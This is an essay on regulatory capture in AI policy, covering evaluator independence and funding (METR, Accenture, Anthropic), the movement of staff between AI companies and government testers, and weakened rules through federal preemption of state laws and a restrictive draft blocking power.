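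James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) tries to explain why American bank regulators came to think like bankers. Kwak argues that people more readily adopt the opinions of members of their own group, people whose status they admire and people they meet socially. An AI regulator could absorb either of two outlooks in this way. Many engineers and investors think outsiders don't understand the technology and should leave it alone, and a regulator who admired them would write weak rules. Many safety researchers, some of whom work at the leading developers, think the technology is extremely dangerous. A regulator from their circle might write strict rules and then trust the companies that talk most about safety, which would suit Anthropic better than Meta.

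### What AI policy experts described

Wei and colleagues have the best evidence on which of these channels matter in American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed interviewees a table of possible channels and asked which ones mattered most.

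| Channel | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies' voluntary safety policies become the starting point for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies' money and computing power steer research |
| Information management | 9 | Developers withhold facts about models and training data, and publicise flattering examples |
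| Status | 7 | Officials defer to people who build models and like to be near famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence press coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, but also speaking invitations too small for ethics rules to catch |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies commented on a federal framework for AI risk |

Most of the channels at the top of the table work through information and status. That agrees with McCarty and partly with Kwak, although no expert thought that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak says they did with finance. The overload Wagner describes hardly appears, but the experts had little chance to see it because there were few binding rules to comment on in early 2024.

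The counts record what experts thought important when given a list of suggestions. They don't measure whether any company changed a policy, and most of the experts did not believe that American AI policy was already captured. Only three discussed companies using AI rules to affect competition. One said that regulatory barriers to entry are beside the point "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This agrees with the comparison of compliance and training costs for paperwork, but less so for continuous outside evaluation. Another thought that developers weren't seeking protection because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic has now sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air.

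One former congressional staffer told the researchers that companies like to fight over technical details. The staffer compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military knows the numbers better and can always produce more. Civil society groups then drop out of a debate that had been political.

### Why regulators need the companies anyway

Keeping the companies out of rule-making would make the rules worse in some ways. People who train models know which computation is hard to count, and a legislator who had never spoken to them might write a compute threshold that nobody could apply. One of the experts pointed out that badly designed regulation is bad for business, so companies may sincerely want the rules to work.

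The same former staffer said that technical staff in congressional offices, whom companies sometimes help to fund, make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This could be capture, or the staff could be recognising unworkable ideas. The interviews aren't enough to tell which. That would require comparing the abandoned proposals with what independent specialists would have advised, and there are few such specialists.

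Drug regulation suggests that relying on a company's data is less dangerous than relying on its judgment. Manufacturers run nearly all the trials of new drugs, but the FDA discusses the design in advance and can analyse the raw results itself. To do the same for frontier models, a regulator would need access to the models and enough staff to test them.

### Government testers

CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom test frontier models, but neither has much legal power to demand access to them. Both work through voluntary agreements with developers, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose future models they want to test.

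In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, while the British one reported government funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Even the larger budget is well below the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone is reportedly paying Accenture. The standard federal pay scale stopped at about $195,000 in 2025, and the leading developers pay experienced researchers several times that. The charities also struggle to match the developers' pay. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that fundraising limits the charity's recruiting because AI companies' pay is "skyrocketing".

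A government can have legal power over developers and still lack expertise. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, but its AI Office pays METR for technical advice on the risk of losing control of AI. METR also belongs to an American government consortium on AI safety and receives money from the British institute. If a few organisations both advise the regulators and assess the companies, one organisation's mistaken assumption could reach every regulator, even if no company planned it.

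### Evaluators paid by the developer

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the testing of very large developers to licensed evaluators, which the developers would choose and hire. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, defends payment for evaluators. It wants the field to follow the model of larger, established industries and pay evaluators fairly.

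Credit rating is one such industry, and a discouraging precedent. Rating agencies such as Moody's estimate the chance that a borrower will fail to repay a bond. Since the 1970s the seller of the bond has usually chosen and paid the agency, and a dissatisfied seller could go to a competitor. According to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. The payment arrangement doesn't explain all of these downgrades, since some resulted from poor models of house prices. But Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, its two larger rivals gave higher ratings, which predicted default less well. More competition among AI evaluators could likewise make them more lenient if developers choose who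 evaluates them.

Another study comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and re-checked part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their emissions. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered.

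Threatening to take work away can also cost a developer less than offering a favour. Suppose Accenture keeps 15% of its $200 million a year from Anthropic as profit (an invented margin) and has four years left on the contract. Losing it would cost Accenture $120 million, while cancelling might cost Anthropic almost nothing if another evaluator could take over. In the worked example, the developer had to spend a dollar to give the evaluator 25 cents of benefit. A threat of this kind needs no such spending, so $50 million would be too small a reward for honesty.

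Accenture, however, has annual revenue of nearly $70 billion and could lose far more from a scandal than from losing one client. A small specialist firm whose only customers were three AI developers would be much easier to intimidate. Specialist evaluators are likely to be in this position for as long as there are few frontier AI developers.

### METR and the money behind it

METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, so the 2026 dispute has been about its donors. In September the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation and claimed that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll". The alleged link is Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor whose foundation funds many AI safety organisations.

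Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claim without endorsing it. Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved up to 0.8% of Anthropic's shares into a nonprofit vehicle, a stake that would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

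METR's account of its funding answers part of the charge. METR says it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. That would rule out a gift directed by Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, but not one from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares. The donors METR names include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, but neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's Good Ventures. Because the list ends with "many others", it doesn't settle whether The American Conservative is right about Open Philanthropy's support.

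Even if the money came from Moskovitz's foundation, METR would have little to lose from a modest fall in Anthropic's value. If METR eventually received 2% of everything the foundation gave away, and a critical report cut Anthropic's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $77 million and METR about $1.5 million, spread over many years. By comparison, METR announced $71 million in new commitments in six months. Bass is thinking of a complete collapse of Anthropic, which would cost METR about $150 million at the same 2% share, but few reports could cause one. Displeasing a funder would matter more, because a funder can stop giving altogether. Nobody has shown that a funder put such pressure on METR.

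Personal ties are harder to dismiss. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' rules would make METR withdraw, because they bar auditors from having lived with or dated the people they audit. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies funded the charities behind a supposedly independent pollution monitor. METR probably fails its own test with much of the public, whatever the quality of its work.

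Barnes's post conceded that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and said it was open to donations from individual laboratory employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR no longer accepts such donations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a common standard for independence, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that it doesn't cover pending job offers and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also objects that the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of losing access to future models.

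METR relies on that access to assess closed models. Its *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The other three covered open-weight Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which METR could test without the developers' cooperation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, as well as its models. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may then describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня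 співробітників*. There are two tiers of evaluators below METR. Those in the lowest, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow checks and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic still decides who meets these criteria. The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank can't dismiss its government examiners, while Anthropic can, as Gyges points out, revoke METR's access. Amodei's November principles would address this by making embedded evaluators compulsory.

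Legal authority wouldn't solve the problem Kwak describes. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its examiners had missed so much. The examiners were public employees, and some worked inside the largest banks, where they had a legal right to be. In Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), staff described colleagues who deferred to the banks, and one recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

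Evaluators are also scarce. METR's website names 25 technical staff, apart from its leaders, and putting teams of six at each of five leading developers would take 30 people. Anthropic alone is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. If a law made outside evaluation compulsory before the supply of evaluators grew, the leading developers would already have theirs, and a newcomer might have to wait for one. This shortage would help the incumbents even if every evaluator were honest. Hot Air's columnist goes further and says that Anthropic has built or funded the only infrastructure capable of doing the work, but that ignores the British institute, among others.

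### Findings the companies might have preferred to avoid

Some of METR's reports are hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic controls it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from automated AI research. It concluded that the staff survey Anthropic cited was little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had treated one missing answer as a negative answer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took into account the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, and had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence. A sceptic could see the second review as a favour to Anthropic, but METR kept the first one public and explained the differences in an appendix, which suggests that it wasn't trying to hide its criticisms.

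The larger test came on November 5, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. After about 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's best guess was that AI use accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

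That estimate is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because investors might welcome news that a company's progress has doubled, and fast progress supports Amodei's case for regulation. Other findings were less flattering. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, a remark thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Thezvi adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they wrote their report to fit a story.

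Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are believable, but a company hiding something embarrassing would also give them.

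Redaction had mattered less earlier in the year. METR stated that, except where the report noted it, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The November report dealt with how Anthropic improves its models, which its competitors would most like to know. As an evaluator gets closer to the information that determines whether a developer is going too fast, the developer has more to lose from publication and outsiders can check less. A regulator with a legal right to the full text could read the passages Anthropic removed, but it would need staff who could tell whether METR had understood them correctly.

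## Movement of staff between companies and regulators

The people best able to understand what Anthropic removed from METR's report work for Anthropic or its competitors. A regulator that wanted these experts would have to hire some of them from the companies it supervised, and would probably lose some of its staff to those companies later. Critics call this movement the revolving door.

An official hired from a developer may still see problems as its engineers do, or still own its shares. An official who hopes to join a developer has a reason to please it while in office, and may later help it deal with former colleagues.

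### Why companies hire officials

The usual suspicion is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) gives the example of Darleen Druyun, a US Air Force official who went to prison for inflating the price of an aircraft lease with Boeing, her future employer. Most such favours, if they happen, wouldn't need a deal, because an official can avoid annoying possible future employers without one.

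Economists have also argued that the prospect of a company job can make officials enforce rules more rigorously. A company that wants someone who understands the rules will look for an official who applied them well, so an ambitious official has reason to work hard and bring tough cases.

Companies might also hire former officials for access to their friends in government or for their knowledge of how the agency works. Even hiring for knowledge can disadvantage a newcomer that can't afford the same advice.

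In *The revolving door*, law professor Wentong Zheng argues that officials may favour more regulation in general because it increases demand for people who understand it. If so, the first staff of an AI licensing office would gain from a complicated licence. Complicated rules cost small developers proportionately more, so such a licence could protect the leaders even if nobody in the office favoured them.

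### What the studies found

The clearest evidence that contacts are worth money comes from lobbyists who used to work for members of Congress. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) measures how their revenue changed when the politician they had worked for left office. When a senator retires, the lobbyist loses that contact but still knows how the Senate works. Former Senate staff immediately lost 24% of their revenue, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist, and the loss lasted.

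Blanes i Vidal and colleagues compared these lobbyists with others linked to politicians of the same party and chamber who stayed in office, so a general swing against one party can't explain the result. The fall in revenue was large when the departing politician had sat on a powerful committee that controlled taxes or spending, and undetectable otherwise. Knowledge must also matter, since the lobbyists kept about three quarters of their revenue.

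The best evidence of leniency towards future employers comes from patent examiners. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked over a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office distributes applications within each specialist group more or less at random, so examiners can't choose the easy ones. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, after allowing for how generous each examiner usually was. For an examiner who normally grants 60 applications in 100, that would mean granting 68 to 71 for a future employer. Later patents cited these grants 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the extra patents were weaker.

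To test whether patent examiners joined certain firms simply because they admired their work, Tabakovic and Wollmann used the location of each examiner's university, which was fixed before the examiner decided any applications. Examiners who left often found jobs near their old university, and while in office they had granted more patents to firms in that area. Examiners who stayed in government showed no such pattern. The leniency was also strongest in years when firms were hiring. This is hard to explain unless examiners were keeping open the option of working for those firms.

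deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, through 284 civil cases about false accounts filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. Those who joined firms specialising in SEC defence had been tougher, whereas lawyers currying favour with future employers should have been more lenient. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a typical firm, the cases of those who joined a firm in the top quarter for such work had 28% higher damages and higher chances of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive.

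However, some enforcement outcomes were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff. deHaan and colleagues also couldn't see investigations that the SEC dropped before filing charges, where a favour would be easiest to hide.

Banks and other financial firms seem to hire regulators partly for their knowledge of risk. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives who had worked at agencies such as the Federal Reserve. In the quarter after a firm hired one, its firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level, and its borrowing fell too. The effect didn't appear when firms hired people from agencies that didn't regulate them. Shive and Forster found little sign of lower fines in the two years before or after a hire, though they could count only public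 penalties.

Emery and Faccio covered much more of the government, using career histories for 420,153 people in top corporate posts. More than half of the 12,869 firms had employed at least one former official. After a firm hired someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year rose by 74–87%. Firms saw no such gain after hiring officials who had been out of government for longer.

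Emery and Faccio interpret this as support for the knowledge hypothesis, but their definition of knowledge includes personal connections, which also lose value over time. These contracts also went badly for the government. Firms that employed former officials were more than twice as likely to renegotiate them, and got price increases 24% larger when they did.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in who the future employer is. An SEC lawyer prosecutes a company but goes to work for a law firm, which loses nothing when the lawyer is tough on its client and may be impressed. A patent examiner deals directly with the law firm that may hire them, and every rejection makes that firm's work harder.

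The effects of staff movement also depend on supervision. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe senior examiners' approval of junior colleagues' decisions as mostly a rubber stamp, whereas SEC cases end up in court records. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues more generally that the same movement of staff can be harmful at one agency and useful at another.

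The same person can face both kinds of incentive. Emery and Faccio cite a study of 245 analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's. Investment banks preferred to hire the more accurate analysts, but an analyst who had been generous to a particular bank was more likely to get a job there.

An AI examiner would resemble a patent examiner in the most important respect, because the developer whose model they test would be their likely future employer. The big decisions would be more visible than those on patents, since refusing to license a leading model or approving one that proved disastrous would be front-page news. But an examiner could also help a developer by choosing a weaker test or accepting an explanation for a strange result, and few outsiders would notice.

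Leniency toward future employers would favour the companies that can hire the most examiners. A start-up with 50 staff can't offer many jobs to former examiners, so examiners would have less reason to be lenient toward it. Emery and Faccio found that firms appoint 10% to 29% more former officials after a large increase in the restrictions that an agency's rules place on them. A new licence would therefore probably lead companies to compete for the officials who wrote it, and the leading developers would hire most of them.

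Some evidence on rule-writing goes against Zheng's idea. Emery and Faccio cite research showing that agency staff who later moved to the private sector issued fewer regulations, with lower compliance costs, than colleagues who stayed. That is more consistent with corrosive capture than with a plan to create work for experts.

### The record in AI

No study like these exists for AI, because the testing institutes are only about three years old. The table lists some prominent moves.

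| Person | Earlier post | Later post | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Governance lead at OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | 2023–24 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind, and OpenAI before that | UK AI Security Institute | 2023–24 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI until 2021, then a nonprofit | Head of AI safety at the US institute | April 2024 |
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist | White House AI adviser | 2025 |
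| Sriram Krishnan | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | White House AI adviser | 2025 |
| Collin Burns | OpenAI and Anthropic | Director of the US centre, for a few days at most | April 2026 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US institute | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister until July 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft | October 2025 |
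| George Osborne | UK finance minister until 2016 | OpenAI | December 2025 |
| Harrison Fields | White House deputy press secretary until August 2025 | Consultant to Anthropic | Confirmed April 2026 |

A list of well-known names can't show how common such moves are, because newspapers rarely report when a junior tester changes jobs. A move also doesn't show that anyone did a favour. Kelly's institute tested Anthropic's models before she joined the company, but it also tested OpenAI's, and nothing public suggests that it treated Anthropic leniently.

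The companies seem to have wanted different things from these hires. Osborne had been out of government for nine years and never regulated AI, so OpenAI presumably wanted his contacts and experience of governments. Kelly and Chhabra knew American AI policy from working on it in government.

Fields is the hardest to classify. He told reporters that he isn't on Anthropic's staff and doesn't lobby for it, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*. The article dates his consulting to 2025 in one place and his work with the company to 2024 in another. The difference matters because the earlier date would put the start of the relationship before his latest White House job. Anthropic's overall lobbying spending also rose, from $180,000 a quarter in early 2024 to $1.1 million by the end of 2025, according to The Daily Beast.

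Sacks and Krishnan came from venture capital firms, which invest in the start-ups that a licence might burden, so an adviser who kept that outlook would be inclined to oppose licensing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Sacks left his White House post earlier in 2026 to join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump has since asked that council for a report on AI risks.

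Some accusations concern funders instead of employers. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a White House technology adviser from 2021 to 2022, used a little-known law to bring in staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and these staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. Matheny later served for a few months as a trustee of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, but its trustees own no Anthropic shares. As with METR, the tie is clearer evidence of a shared outlook than of a favour.

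The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 didn't put the revolving door among the six most common channels of industry influence. Most of the moves into the companies in the table came after those interviews.

American law bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave. It also permanently bars all former officials from representing others before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they handled personally. A licence application would probably count as a specific matter, but a general testing standard wouldn't. An official who wrote the standard could therefore leave and help a developer meet it the next day.

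Rules on former officials usually don't cover behind-the-scenes advice. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, couldn't appear before the SEC for a year but could still advise his new colleagues. In Britain, an official committee told Sunak not to lobby the government for his new employers for two years after he left office. European Commission officials must report new jobs for two years after leaving, and the Commission can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests.

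When people move from companies to regulators, US ethics rules normally keep them away from matters involving a former employer for a year. The rules never applied to Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom the Commerce Department picked to run its testing centre in April 2026, because the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing his paperwork (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

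Anthropic was suing the government at the time, so his removal may have had more to do with that dispute than with a general concern about conflicts of interest. If so, the administration was keeping out a company it disliked, which is a different danger from capture by the industry.

### Pay, shares and a small pool

A modest pay gap is enough to tempt patent examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann estimate that examiners earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years in the job. A patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. An AI researcher who leaves government can expect to earn several times their old salary.

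Scarce skills may weaken the temptation to be lenient, because a researcher who has them could be strict with one developer and still get an offer from four others. But patent examiners were lenient both to the firms that later hired them and to other firms in the same postal district, whose grant rates were 6% to 11% higher. Most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters around San Francisco, so an examiner hoping to work there might be a little more lenient with all of them, and would have no such reason to favour a newcomer in Texas or Paris.

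Company shares create a conflict of interest for staff who join a regulator. Suppose a researcher leaves Anthropic for a government job and keeps $5 million of Anthropic shares. A decision that changed the company's value by 1% would change the researcher's wealth by $50,000, about a quarter of the top salary on the standard federal pay scale. The researcher would gain from strict tests for a rival and from lenient ones for Anthropic. US law makes it a crime for officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances, with an exemption for small holdings of listed shares.

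Now that Anthropic has listed, this conflict is easier to remove. Staff of a private company may be unable to sell their shares, but owners of listed shares can usually sell once any initial restrictions end. Government officials who sell to avoid a conflict can also postpone the tax. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed earlier in 2026, and Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* expected OpenAI to follow. Selling doesn't remove the influence of an offer a developer might make later, which could include shares worth far more than the salary.

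The government itself might become a shareholder in AI companies. In June 2026, Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the stakes to fund savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a national investment fund. The talks were at an early stage, and most of the industry disliked the idea. Lutnick's department runs the testing centre, and under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary would issue the emergency orders. An official who owns shares can sell them or stand aside from a decision, but the whole government could not stand aside. It would lose money whenever it blocked a company it partly owned, and might gain when it blocked that company's competitors.

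### What a hiring ban would cost

A regulator could refuse to hire anyone who had worked for a leading developer. Its staff would then hold no shares from those jobs and would have less sympathy for the developers, but the regulator would lose much of its expertise. The British institute could not have hired Leung and Irving, and the American institute could not have hired Christiano. A ban would also exclude people who had left a developer because they thought it was reckless, and who know where to look for problems.

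The evidence of bias is weaker for regulators who come from industry than for those who leave for it. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who came from private firms and those who didn't. Emery and Faccio cite one study in which American broadcasting regulators with an industry background favoured broadcasters, and a later one that found their background unimportant. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, also describe the research on SEC enforcement staff who leave for private practice as inconclusive, but there is solid evidence of leniency among departing staff in at least one case, that of patent examiners.

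A ban on joining developers after leaving government would probably deter some researchers from entering government at all. For this reason, Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against using their results to argue for such bans. They add that the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder. However, Emery and Faccio cite research on American insurance commissioners, 38% of whom joined the industry when their terms ended. Those who did had been more lenient beforehand, and supervision was stricter where state law restricted the move.

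The job of running the US testing centre is already hard to fill. Chris Fall, who came from the Energy Department and a research nonprofit, resigned as director in July after three months, although an official told Axios that the department had always seen him as a temporary choice (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been acting director since. In November the centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent head (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

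A regulator loses less expertise by keeping staff off work on their former employers than by refusing to hire from developers at all. If a testing office hired 20 specialists, four from each of five leading developers, and nobody worked on their old company's models, 16 would still be available for any given model. The rule doesn't work for the director, who has to answer for every decision. If it had covered every past employer, Burns would have had to stand aside from decisions about two of the five companies. There is therefore a better case for barring former developer staff from running a regulator than from working in one.

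## Capture that weakens the rules

Patent examiners who favoured their future employers granted them weak patents. AI examiners with the same motive would approve models that deserved more scrutiny. A mild rule with official approval can be worth more to a company than a strict one, because a strict licence also restricts the company that asked for it. Much of the argument about AI licensing is instead based on the assumption that companies want strict rules because they exclude competitors.

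Suppose, with invented numbers, that official approval under either a strict licence or a mild rule would earn a leading developer an extra $300 million a year from cautious customers such as hospitals. The strict licence would also keep out a rival, which is worth another $800 million a year, but delays to the developer's own models would cost it $1.5 billion, leaving it $400 million a year worse off. The mild rule would keep nobody out and would cost $50 million in paperwork and audits, but it would override state laws that would have cost the developer $100 million, leaving it $350 million better off. The developer would prefer the strict licence only if the delays cost less than $750 million.

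### Carpenter's account of corrosive capture

In Carpenter and Moss's account, corrosive capture can produce a weak statute or leave a strong one unenforced. The firms behind it want fewer costly rules and less enforcement, and may not care who enters the market.

A claim that capture weakened the rules must meet the same standard of proof as any other claim of capture, but there are more rival explanations to rule out. An agency may enforce weakly because it has too few staff. Legislators may sincerely believe that an industry needs freedom, and a president may have promised to cut regulation before any lobbyist asked. The most useful evidence links a particular weakness to a particular company, for example by showing that the company drafted the clause that created it.

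Drug approval shows how a term that weakens regulation can look like a reasonable reform. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, or to need a serious new warning. FDA staff disputed the data. Patients had also campaigned for faster reviews, so even a confirmed effect wouldn't prove capture. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market, whereas under OpenAI's blueprint the model could be released.

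### Overriding stricter state laws

A federal law can set a floor, which state laws may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. A company that would otherwise have to follow fifty states' rules has an obvious reason to want a low ceiling.

OpenAI's blueprint is most detailed on the parts that help the company. Khan finds that it specifies pre-emption of state law "far more fully" than the measurement methods, definitions and assessors on which the rest depends. If Congress enacted pre-emption first, state law would stop applying before the federal system could work. The gap could be small for disclosure, since Khan also notes that Congress could copy existing templates. It would matter more for any new duty that a state wanted to impose while CAISI was still developing its tests.

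The June House draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving laws on their use alone, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards that moved into federal law. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft turned the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. At the December panel that Keith reports, Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI". If CAISI needed two of those years to build its tests, states would have given up their powers over AI development for two years with little federal testing in return.

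The override didn't necessarily come from the companies. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. As in ordinary bargaining, each sponsor had a reason to accept the other's half of the bill.

Supporters of a single standard argue that differing state laws waste money. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute commentary on Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, calls a patchwork of state laws costly, confusing and self-defeating. Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group CCIA, told the December panel that it burdens smaller businesses most. He gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they can collect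 to do it. Those requirements do conflict, but the frontier safety laws don't conflict in this way. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts, which would meet most of Schruers's objection.

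Banking offers a discouraging precedent. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and is funded by their fees, exempted them from state laws against predatory lending. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia and colleagues, 2012) found signs that, in states with strong laws, national banks' mortgages then became riskier compared with those of lenders the states could still regulate.

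### A power to block that is hard to use

A law can give the government power to stop a dangerous model but attach conditions that make the power nearly useless. Critics say Anthropic did this in a draft bill it circulated in Congress. Politico obtained the draft and published it on October 16, 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent threat of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or badly injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could halt one.

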